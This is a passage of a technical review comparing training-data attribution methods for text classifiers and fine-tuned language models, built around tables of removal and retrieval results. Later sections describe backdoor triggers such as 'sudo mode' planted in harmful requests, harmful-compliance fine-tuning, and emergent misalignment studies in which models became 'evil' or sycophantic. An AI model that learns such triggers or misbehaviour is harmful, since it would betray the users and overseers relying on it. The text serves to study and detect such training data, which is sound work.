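| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Representations, distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
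| Representations, cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Representations, dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Influence function, cosine form | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| GradDot | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| GradCos | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |
| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |

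Every method clearly beats random removal when 500 examples are removed, which is 7% of the SST-2 training set and 5% of the MNLI sample. When only 50 are removed, many of the differences are small compared with the standard deviation of random removal, about 0.02. On MNLI, similarity does best with 50 removed, but GradDot and the influence function do best with 500. So the test supports similarity as a workable substitute but doesn't show which method is best in general.

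Models trained on MNLI often assume that one sentence implies another if the two share most of their words. Another test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs for which this assumption fails. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took the HANS pairs that BERT wrongly labelled as implications and measured the word overlap in the highest-scoring training pair for each. The overlap averaged 0.40 for random pairs, 0.43 for influence functions and GradDot, and 0.55 or 0.56 for GradCos, for the cosine form of the influence function, and for similarity measured by cosine or distance. Similarity in a general-purpose sentence encoder that had not been fine-tuned on the task did no better than random selection, so the match comes from what BERT learned during fine-tuning. The test didn't involve retraining, so it doesn't show that the retrieved pairs caused the errors.

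Another test used each SST-2 training sentence as its own query. GradCos ranked the sentence itself first for 95.9% of queries, while influence functions did so for 0.01%. This tests normalisation more than influence, because a gradient's cosine with itself is always 1. Without normalisation, a few examples with large gradients ranked at the top for every query.

### What agreement between methods can show

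The correlation between two scores does not measure how well either one matches the results of retraining the model. If two scores each have a correlation of 0.6 with the true effects and their errors are independent, their correlation with each other is only 0.36. With independent errors, it would still be 0.36 if one score had a correlation of 0.9 with the true effects and the other had 0.4.

In a two-class model such as the SST-2 classifier, much of the disagreement between GradCos and cosine similarity can come from a difference in sign. The loss gradients at the two outputs are equal and opposite, so the cosine between two last-layer gradients, ignoring the bias, equals the cosine between the activations if the labels match and its negative if they differ. GradCos and cosine similarity therefore rank examples with the query's label in the same order and the rest in opposite orders. Their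 overall correlation can be low even when both give the same list of helpful examples from the query's class.

High agreement can be just as misleading. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that the Hessian may be unnecessary because influence functions and GradDot rank examples so similarly. But they used a large scaling factor to help LiSSA converge, which may explain part of the agreement. If the scaled Hessian is tiny, each LiSSA step adds almost the same vector, so the result is close to a multiple of the query's gradient unless LiSSA runs for a very long time. The influence function then ranks examples almost exactly as GradDot does.

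### The cancellation effect

Like Pezeshkpour and colleagues, many researchers reduce the computation by using only the last layer. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong layer for language. They attribute this to the cancellation effect, in which training examples have large gradients for some weights but in opposite directions, so the weights hardly change.

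Suppose, for example, that 50 training examples push the bias of a two-class model up by 1 and another 50 push it down by 1. The bias doesn't change, but it still adds 1 or −1 to the gradient product of every pair of examples. All the examples of a class get the same contribution, so it doesn't help identify which of them matters for a particular query.

Yeh and colleagues measure the effect for a group of weights W with the cancellation ratio

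C(W) = (sum of the lengths of all training examples' gradients for W, times the learning rate) ÷ (distance that W moves)

where both quantities are added up over the checkpoints. The ratio is high when large gradients produce little movement. They computed it for a small convolutional network trained on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. The network had 102 biases among its 21,222 parameters, not counting the embeddings. The biases' gradients added up to slightly more than those of the weights, although the biases moved only a sixth as far. Leaving the biases out of TracIn improved its results in a removal test: removing helpful examples lowered the output for the correct class by 0.065 instead of 0.036.

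The next table compares layers without their biases. The last two columns give the average change in the output for the query's correct class after removing the highest-scoring (helpful) or lowest-scoring (harmful) training examples. With a good scoring method, the first change is strongly negative and the second strongly positive.

| Layers used for TracIn | Cancellation ratio | Helpful removed | Harmful removed |
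|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two layers with the least cancellation gave better results than the two with the most. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to "shared logic" in later layers, where the gradients of different examples are more alike. The average cosine between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. But these results come from one four-layer network, and using all the layers did about as well as using only the first.

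Large contributions that cancel can still be correct. In the case of the bias, deleting the 50 examples that push it up would let the other 50 pull it down.

### TracIn on word embeddings

Yeh and colleagues apply TracIn to the embedding table alone, a method they call TracIn-WE. Since a sentence has zero gradient for the words it doesn't contain, the dot product reduces to a sum over shared words:

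score = Σ (query's gradient for word w) · (training example's gradient for word w)

The full score sums this over checkpoints. Two sentences typically share fewer than five words, so the sum takes very little computation. For long texts, a variant keeps only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each sentence.

The score depends on the context of shared words as well as on which words are shared, because the gradient for a word passes back through all the later layers. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with MNLI pairs containing "not". The word contributed 0.34 when both pairs used it as an ordinary negation and had the same label, −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when one pair used it in "not only". Sentences with no words in common can still get a score through the special tokens that mark the start and end of every input.

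The removal tests covered toxic comments, AG News and MNLI. The first two used a small BERT fine-tuned on 50,000 examples, with between 10 and 100 of them removed per query and ten retraining runs for each number removed. The MNLI test used BERT-Base, the full training set and up to 5,000 removals. Each table cell gives the average change after removing helpful examples, followed by the average change after removing harmful ones.

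| Data and model | TracIn, last layer | Word-overlap variant | TracIn-WE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013, 0.023 | −0.067, 0.063 | −0.100, 0.149 |
| AG News, BERT | −0.021, 0.028 | −0.090, 0.072 | −0.166, 0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT | 0.006, 0.026 | −0.004, 0.005 | −0.198, 0.169 (ten positions) |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001, 0.003 | −0.001, 0.006 | −0.030, 0.033 |
| Toxic comments, little overlap | −0.006, 0.010 | n/a | −0.018, 0.026 |

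The word-overlap variant replaces last-layer activation similarity with a standard measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. With BERT, it beats last-layer TracIn on toxic comments and news, so shared vocabulary accounts for a good part of the gain over that method on those tasks. It fails on MNLI, where one negation can change the label. TracIn-WE does well on all three tasks, which supports the claim that its gradients also reflect context.

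The last row limits each query to the 5,000 training comments that share the least vocabulary with it. TracIn-WE still comes first, but only with frozen embeddings. When the embeddings were trainable, no method chose examples whose removal changed the prediction.

The BERT comparisons are strong evidence that last-layer scores miss influential examples. They don't show that the first layer is the best choice, because they left out the layers between the embeddings and the last layer. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim to models trained as a whole to produce a single classification.

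### The 2025 reply

Vitel and Chhabra (2025) also tested the middle layers in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and four models: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. For each task they took up to 4,500 training examples, flipped 20% of the labels, and fine-tuned with LoRA. They then scored every training example by its average influence on 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scoring 30% and retrained. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

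The embeddings had the lowest average cancellation in the three models for which Vitel and Chhabra report it. But cancellation barely predicted accuracy after filtering. For TracIn with averaged scores, the rank correlation between the two was 0.0 on RoBERTa, 0.1 on Llama and 0.0 on Mistral. For other methods and ways of combining scores, it ranged from −0.4 to 0.3. The share of the flipped labels that a method removed was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 for averaged scores, so the test could detect a useful measure. However, Vitel and Chhabra computed cancellation at one checkpoint instead of over the whole run.

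They also prove that including weights with high cancellation can help to separate a mislabelled example from a correct one, as a model with two parameters illustrates. The entries are gradients, and the cancellation ratio here is the sum of their sizes divided by the size of their sum.

| Parameter | Mislabelled example | Correct example | Cancellation ratio | Validation example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
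| θ | −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ω | −1 | 0.99 | 199 | 1 |

With θ alone, the two training examples score −2 and 1, a difference of 3. With both parameters, they score −3 and 1.99, a difference of 4.99. Including the nearly cancelled parameter widens the difference because the two examples pull it in opposite directions, and finding wrong labels requires telling such examples apart.

The theorem guarantees only that such a validation example exists. If the validation gradient for ω were −1, the difference would shrink to 1.01, and Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that including such weights can also hurt. The theorem also doesn't depend on the sign of the difference, so a score that wrongly ranked the mislabelled example highest would satisfy it too. The theorem refutes a general rule against weights with high cancellation, but the experiments are better evidence about real models.

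### Which layers, and how to combine them

With averaged scores, the classification head (the final layer, which outputs the label) was usually among the worst choices, as Yeh and colleagues would predict. The best choice varied by method and model. TracIn on RoBERTa did best with the embeddings, and DataInf with the last quarter of the attention layers. On Qwen and Mistral, the first half of the attention layers usually worked best. On Llama, no group of layers beat random removal.

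Vitel and Chhabra froze the embedding weights, which may put that layer at a disadvantage, since frozen weights cannot contribute to any change in the loss. The tasks also differed, because Yeh and colleagues removed examples that affect one query, while Vitel and Chhabra removed examples that lower overall accuracy.

The choice of layer matters less with positional voting, a different way of combining scores. Each validation example gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. Vitel and Chhabra add up the votes over layers and over the validation examples that the model classifies correctly, then remove the training examples with the most votes. This prevents very large scores from dominating the total and high scores for some validation examples from canceling low ones for others.

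The table gives the accuracy of Mistral, in percent, after filtering with TracIn. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Layers | QNLI, average | QNLI, voting | CoLA, average | CoLA, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 79.4 | 82.2 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Attention 1–8 | 80.4 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 80.1 |
| Attention 9–16 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| Attention 17–24 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
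| Attention 25–32 | 73.0 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Classification head | 71.0 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| All | 72.1 | 84.4 | 75.5 | 76.4 |
| Random removal | 76.9 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

On QNLI, voting raised the head's result from well below random removal to the level of the best attention layers. The head evidently had enough information to find the wrong labels, but averaging hid it. Adding up ranks over the same validation examples raised the result only to 72.3%, so voting's gain comes from concentrating on the lowest scores. On CoLA, however, scores from the later layers did worse than random removal even with voting.

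Vitel and Chhabra recommend voting for TracIn and DataInf, but voting made cosine scores worse on Mistral. They also recommend taking scores from the second LoRA matrix in the part of each attention layer that computes what tokens pass to one another. Scores from these weights were best at identifying flipped labels in every model. On Llama, cosine scores from these weights in two middle layers beat random removal when combined by voting. But Vitel and Chhabra picked those two layers because scores from them had identified the most flipped labels in the same experiments, so the result needs a test on new data.

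### Training on only the top-ranked examples

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on only the 100 highest-scoring examples for a query, rather than removing those examples, and checked whether the resulting model made the same prediction as one trained on all the data. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of test for MNLI, fact-checking and question answering.

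On SST-2, the predictions matched for 98.6% of queries with cosine similarity of representations, 99.8% with last-layer GradCos, 99.0% with representer points and 28% with random examples. The three high percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because a method could pass this test by choosing examples of the predicted class at random. If nearly all 100 examples have the same label, the new model will predict that label for almost any input.

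A second experiment avoids this problem by pooling the top ten examples for each of 500 queries into one training set of 5,000 examples, counting repeats. The table gives the percent accuracy on those queries. LCQMC is a dataset of Chinese question pairs, some of which match in meaning.

| Training data | SST-2 | MNLI | LCQMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.0 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Representation similarity | 91.6 | 80.8 | 84.8 |
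| GradCos | 92.6 | 79.2 | 84.6 |
| Representer points | 45.0 | 31.8 | 50.4 |

Similarity and GradCos again perform almost equally. Gu and colleagues did not report a model trained on 5,000 random examples, so the table doesn't show how much careful selection helps. Representer points fail badly in the table when used for many queries at once. On LCQMC, 98% of their top 1,000 examples came from a small group with very large gradients, whatever the query.

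Gu and colleagues checked 100 of those examples by hand and found that 26 had the wrong label, compared with 5 in a random sample of 100. These errors occurred naturally, so the link between large gradients and wrong labels is not limited to tests with deliberately flipped labels.

### What holds across tasks

In both Pezeshkpour's and Gu's experiments, gradient-based scores without normalisation kept selecting the same few examples with large gradients, as they had on images, so the reasons for normalising also apply to text.

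Removal tests of last-layer scores gave contradictory results, probably in part because they deleted different amounts of data. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a large effect when they used the scores to remove 5 to 7% of the training data, while Yeh and colleagues found little effect when they removed at most 0.2% in toxic comment and news classification. Last-layer scores may identify a broad group of relevant examples without ranking the most important ones first. Someone who plans to inspect only ten examples needs a more precise ranking.

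How useful word overlap is and which layer works best both depend on the task. A word-overlap score is a strong baseline for classifying topics and toxic language but not for MNLI, and scores from late layers can be used to find wrong labels on QNLI but not on CoLA. Before relying on a layer, an engineer can deliberately flip some labels and count how many can be found using the scores, although this only tests how well the layer works for finding wrong labels.

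None of these studies tests a curvature correction for the whole model against retraining. The best evidence for such a correction in text classification is still the LDS of TRAK on QNLI and of SOURCE on BERT classifiers. Both methods use gradients from many layers.

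## Reliability in fine-tuned text generators

A classifier gives one label, but a text generator writes one token at a time, and each token has its own probability given the text before it. To score training examples for a whole response, researchers usually treat the response as the label. Its loss is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability of each token. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the influence score has a term for every pair of a query token and a training token:

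score = (1/n) Σ Σ g(query token)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(training token)

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of loss because it is available for every language task and tends to track task-specific measures such as accuracy.

The tokens in a response don't contribute equally, because the low-loss penalty applies to each one separately through the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose a response opens with "Certainly", which had a probability of 0.4, and then gives a false date, which had a probability of 0.98. The factors are 0.6 and 0.02, so "Certainly" can count 30 times as much as the date. To find the source of the date, it is better to score that token alone or replace its loss with the negative log-odds, as TRAK does.

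Summing over tokens also tends to give long training examples large gradients, which cosine similarity corrects. The loss is measured on one fixed response, so if it rises after retraining, the model has become less likely to write that exact text but may still write a paraphrase.

### What low-rank fine-tuning changes

Most of the experiments below use LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If G is the gradient W would have if it were trained, the gradients are GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. Each is a version of G compressed by the other matrix, so two training examples can have different full gradients and still get the same score. This doesn't make predictions about small changes to the LoRA model less accurate, because a small step in B and A cannot move W + BA in the directions lost to compression either.

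As with text classifiers, a response may come almost entirely from pretraining, but every method still ranks some fine-tuning example first. Retraining with LoRA takes little compute, so researchers can run removal tests on models with billions of parameters. Many still rely on retrieval tests instead.

### Retrieval tests on Llama and Mistral

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, conclude that influence functions perform poorly in most settings, and the 2025 conference version keeps that conclusion. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA. They then compared representation similarity with GradDot, LiSSA and DataInf on three kinds of task:

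- For harmful data, they mixed 20 harmful requests and compliant answers with up to 230 ordinary instructions. The query is a harmful response, and the 20 harmful examples count as relevant.
- For class attribution, they used three sets of 1,000 examples: sentences with five emotions, ten ways of rewriting a sentence, and ten types of arithmetic problem. Examples of the query's class count as relevant.
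- For backdoors, they added trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" to harmful requests. Examples with the query's trigger count as relevant.

The table gives the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked example was relevant, first for Llama 2 and then for Mistral.

| Task | GradDot | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 | 0.1, 21.2 | 0.3, 21.2 | 7.3, 10.0 | 97.7, 96.0 |
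| Emotions | 26.7, 43.8 | 27.2, 43.7 | 33.2, 35.5 | 88.5, 92.2 |
| Sentence rewriting | 14.0, 54.0 | 15.0, 54.1 | 39.0, 32.0 | 100, 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0, 94.0 | 98.0, 94.0 | 99.0, 96.0 | 100, 100 |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0, 82.0 | 72.0, 82.0 | 73.0, 79.0 | 100, 100 |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 42.6, 20.0 | 42.6, 20.0 | 26.0, 16.3 | 100, 95.7 |

Representation similarity scores highest in every row, usually by a wide margin. The influence methods did much better when half of the training examples were harmful, ranking a harmful example first for 82.5 to 95% of queries.

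A random choice among the 250 examples would be harmful 8% of the time, so GradDot's 0.1% on Llama 2 is too far below chance to be explained by noise alone. Certain harmless examples probably ranked first for nearly every query, as images with very long gradients did in earlier tests. Li and colleagues did not test this with a cosine version of the gradient scores.

Representation similarity also missed more harmful examples than the table suggests. On Mistral, it nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but its top 20 matches contained only 16% of the 20 harmful examples. The influence methods did worse, at 10 to 11%.

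### Testing the three explanations

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results. The first is that the curvature correction has almost no effect. They argue that a LoRA model's Hessian has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in few directions, so the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to the identity divided by λ. Influence functions would then reduce to dot products of gradients, up to a constant factor.

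Low rank alone does not justify the proposed approximation. With λ = 0.1, the damped inverse scales a direction with a curvature of 10 by about 0.1, while the approximation scales it by 10. The training gradients lie in the curved directions, though most directions may be flat, because the Gauss-Newton matrix is built from the same gradients. The approximation therefore works only if the damping is much larger than the curvature in those directions. This may have been the case for LiSSA, since its scores in the table are always within one point of GradDot's. DataInf differs from GradDot by 25 points on sentence rewriting with Llama 2, so its correction was not negligible.

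Their second reason is that nobody knows when fine-tuning has converged. Across their training checkpoints, the accuracy of GradDot and DataInf was low and unstable, while representation similarity stayed accurate. This is consistent with gradients vanishing on examples the model has learned. It may be a reason to add up scores over several checkpoints, as TracIn does, but their comparison did not include TracIn.

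The third reason is that influence functions are defined in terms of parameter changes, which Li and colleagues infer do not reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13. Yet the share of harmful requests that the model complied with changed by 0.24 percentage points after training on the harmless data and by 90.71 after training on the harmful data.

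But an influence function multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so the result depends on the direction of the change, not just the distance. If the query's gradient is (1, 0), a shift of (0.13, 0) changes the loss by 0.13, while an equally long shift of (0, 0.13) leaves it unchanged. MAGIC's near-perfect predictions for a LoRA-tuned model are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the definition is at fault.

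### Do these tasks measure influence?

The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. Llama 2 complied with 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture, and with less than 1% after training on harmless data alone. This doesn't show that each harmful example had more effect on a given response than every harmless one. The 20 harmful examples train much the same behavior, so deleting any one of them may change very little.

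The class labels are weaker evidence, for the same reasons as in the same-class test on images. An example labelled "sadness" can help a model answer "joy" by teaching the answer format, and representation similarity can score 100% just by finding similar examples.

In their one experiment that involved further training, Li and colleagues pooled each method's top-ranked examples for all queries and fine-tuned new models on each pool. On the emotion and sentence-rewriting tasks, the pool chosen by representation similarity gave higher accuracy than those chosen by influence methods. On arithmetic, all the pools did about as well as the full dataset. This is better evidence than retrieval results, but it measures how useful a whole pool is. A method that picks the same few examples with large gradients for many queries produces a pool with little variety, which alone could lower accuracy. Deleting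 the examples from the full training set would have tested their influence more directly.

### DATE-LM's retrieval tasks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests a wider range of methods, including the cosine versions that Li and colleagues left out. Its three tasks are choosing training data, finding unsafe training examples and tracing facts. For the last two, the researchers label the relevant examples in advance.

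The safety task hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version adds safe refusals of unsafe requests. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. In the fact task, Jiao and colleagues replace names in the supporting documents with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that shared words no longer identify the relevant documents. The score is recall, the share of the relevant documents that rank in the top 50.

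These results are for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. LESS, a gradient method for LoRA, adjusts gradients for the Adam optimiser, compresses them and compares them by cosine similarity.

| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, refusals added | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | n/a | n/a | 0.236 |
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| GradDot | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 |
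| GradCos | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 0.475 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |

Representation similarity is best at finding unsafe examples, and GradCos is best at finding facts. On the larger Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the two had nearly the same recall for facts, at 0.625 and 0.626. On Pythia, another model with 1 billion parameters, LESS came first on all three measures.

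The three cosine scores in the table beat GradDot, DataInf and EK-FAC in every column. This supports the suspicion that gradient length caused part of the failure in Li and colleagues' tests. DataInf performs almost identically to GradDot, as expected if averaging the inverses removes most of the curvature correction. EK-FAC does somewhat better, but Jiao and colleagues did not test it with normalised gradients, so the benchmark doesn't show how well curvature correction and normalisation work together.

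The refusals make this a better test of influence because training on a refusal should make an unsafe answer less likely. A good influence score would therefore rank refusals near the bottom for an unsafe query, but many ranked near the top because they share the topic and style of the unsafe examples. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the score for representation similarity fell from 0.989 to 0.585, while the score for WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. Such a classifier is the safer choice for removing unsafe data, and it needs no attribution.

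### How far the rankings agree

If different methods work best on different tasks, they may be ranking examples by different properties. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 scores with each other, without judging which was right. The study fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents for each pairing of model and dataset. The scores fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, and shared words.

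The rank correlation between gradient scores and embedding scores was negligible. Correlations were higher within each family, but only the two embedding models' scores were strongly correlated. The grouping changed little between models.

Schoenegger and Roth also measured how often one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families of methods. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for embeddings and shared words. Gradient products predicted quite well which document would rank higher under a curvature-corrected score computed with DataInf's formula, but the average rank correlation between the two scores was negligible.

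Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement on the relative importance of documents without agreement on the full ranking. But a full ranking is made up of the orderings of pairs of documents, and Kendall's τ, one of their rank correlations, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Their prediction test fits one coefficient for each query, and that coefficient can be negative, so two exactly opposite rankings would score nearly 100%. An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is still near zero, the two methods must agree on some queries and reverse each other on others, which would be a serious problem for anyone using one as a substitute for the other.

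In individual matches, BM25 often matched on repeated instructions in the prompts. Gradients and internal states sometimes grouped safety refusals with questions about the model's knowledge cutoff, which are unrelated in topic but call for a similar kind of answer.

Small changes to a query can also change which training examples a gradient method selects. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of the same queries with small changes in wording or format, and used each version to select 5% of a training pool. For LESS, the average overlap, defined as the number of shared examples divided by the number in at least one of the two selections, was 48% on Llama 2 and 40% on Qwen3. An overlap of 40% means that two selections of equal size share 57% of their examples. On one set of maths problems with Qwen3, the overlap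 was 13%, so the selections shared less than a quarter of their examples. These figures are far above the 3% expected from random selections, but they show that a single phrasing of a query is a poor basis for choosing data. Using gradients from one middle layer, chosen for its stability, raised the average overlap to 56% on Llama 2 and 47% on Qwen3.

### Retraining on selected data

Jiao and colleagues also used the scores to select fine-tuning data for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, then trained the model on that data and tested it. The next table gives accuracy in percent on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), maths (GSM8K) and reasoning (BBH). RDS+ is a weighted form of representation similarity.

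| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of three runs | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 | 1 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6 |
| GradCos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11 |

Only RDS+ on MMLU scored more than a point above the best random run. GradCos did worse than all three random runs on two of the tests, but it was among the better methods in both retrieval tasks. In the pretraining version of this test, with a 1-billion-parameter model, no method beat random selection by much more than one point. A classifier trained to recognise educational text did about as well as the best attribution method, or better.

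Gu, Pang and Shen had slightly more success. Their method, which combines the stable layer's gradients with text similarity, beat random selection by an average of 2.1 points on Llama 2 and 1.0 on Qwen3 over five tests. Data selection is demanding because the chosen examples also have to be varied and correct, and a good score for each example doesn't guarantee either.

Jiao and colleagues also retrained models after deleting training data. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the model safer, and removing the documents that attribution methods linked to a fact changed the model's answers. These results support using the scores to find groups of examples responsible for a model's behavior.

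### Training an encoder to predict attribution

Sun and colleagues use retraining results to teach a similarity measure which examples matter. Their method, AirRep, starts from GTE-Small, a text-embedding model with 30 million parameters, and trains it in four steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples from a pool of 100,000, and fine-tune a small language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on each.
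2. Measure every model's loss on 10,000 other examples.
3. Repeat this with 100 different pools, which gives 10,000 fine-tuned models.
4. Train the encoder so that, for each query, subsets that led to a lower loss get a higher score.

AirRep scores an example by the dot product of its vector and the query's. For a subset, it takes a weighted average of these scores, with weights proportional to e^|score|, so the examples with the largest scores, positive or negative, count most. If three examples score 2, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the subset scores about 1.09, compared with a plain average of 0.33.

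The test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on new data, with 100 retrained models per dataset. The datasets are FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu, which contain instructions, and SafeRLHF, which contains safe and unsafe responses.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 18,432 | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| LESS | 8,196 | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.256 |
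| LoGra, normalised | 18,432 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 |
| Word overlap | n/a | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.249 |
| Last-layer activations | 896 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.119 |
| GTE-Small, untrained for attribution | 384 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 |

The activations score close to zero on all three instruction datasets, and every gradient method does clearly better. Li and colleagues found the opposite, and the main difference between the studies is the test. Similar activations identify examples of the same kind, but they are almost useless for predicting which random subset of instructions will lower the loss on a query. The models and data also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

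A retrieval test on SafeRLHF shows the same divergence between LDS and retrieval accuracy within one dataset. AirRep has a far higher LDS than GTE-Small, but its best match shared the query's safety label less often, for 87.2% of queries compared with 90.6%.

AirRep's average LDS is 0.262, compared with 0.185 for LoGra. Much of this lead depends on the weighted average, since a version trained with a plain average reached only 0.198. The gain is therefore mostly in predicting the effect of a group. Adding the weights to LoGra without training helped very little. The lead also varies by dataset and is only 0.002 on Tulu.

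Once trained, AirRep is about 80 times faster than LoGra and stores 1/48 as many numbers. If a user needs a new encoder, Sun and colleagues estimate that the faster scoring makes up for the training time after about 475,000 scored examples, or 5.6 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. That estimate uses a smaller training set, just large enough for AirRep to match a compressed version of LoGra with an average LDS of 0.138. Reaching the full accuracy in the table takes more training, so the break-even point is later.

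The same encoder also worked for Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, where it did about as well as the best gradient methods. Reusing the encoder avoids retraining it, but AirRep then gives all of these models the same scores, so it can't explain why two of them respond differently after training on the same data.

### Attribution to a concept

A single response may be a poor description of what someone wants to explain. If a model threatens a user and mentions tax law along the way, its gradient reflects both. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the response's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept, such as "evil" behaviour, by a direction v in the activations of one layer. If a(q) is the vector of activations for the query, the strength of the concept is the dot product v·a(q). In the removal convention,

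fall in the concept's strength when z goes ≈ −(1/n) · ∇(v·a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The minus sign appears because this quantity is a fall, while the formula for the loss gives a rise. Kowal and colleagues use EK-FAC to approximate the curvature.

They also derive two faster scores by replacing the Hessian with the identity, then doing the same to the matrix that links the query's activations to the training example's. Projection difference measures how much more strongly the training answer activates the concept than the model's own answer to the same prompt does. Vector filter uses only the training answer. Both approximations are drastic, and they remove the query from the score. Scoring 1,000 training examples took 57 seconds with vector filter, 142 with projection difference, and 1,170 with Concept Influence, about the same as with an ordinary influence function. The times for Concept Influence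 and the ordinary influence function exclude fitting the curvature.

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong maths answers. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had another language model rate the retrained models' responses from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

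With every kind of score, removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the rating substantially in at least some settings. For evil behaviour in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets, ahead of ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could make the model worse than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to about 10. The faster scores did well when the training topic was close to the behaviour being rated, but vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths errors. For sycophancy, projection difference worked best on opinions and medical advice.

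This is stronger evidence than a retrieval test, because it measures how retrained models behave. It also shows that ordinary influence functions can find the training data responsible for a behaviour in LoRA-tuned generators. But half of each dataset was bad. Li and colleagues also found that influence methods did well at that proportion, but their accuracy collapsed when harmful examples were rare. The concept direction also gives Concept Influence information about the behaviour that a few sample responses may not contain, so its advantage doesn't come only from a better estimate of influence.

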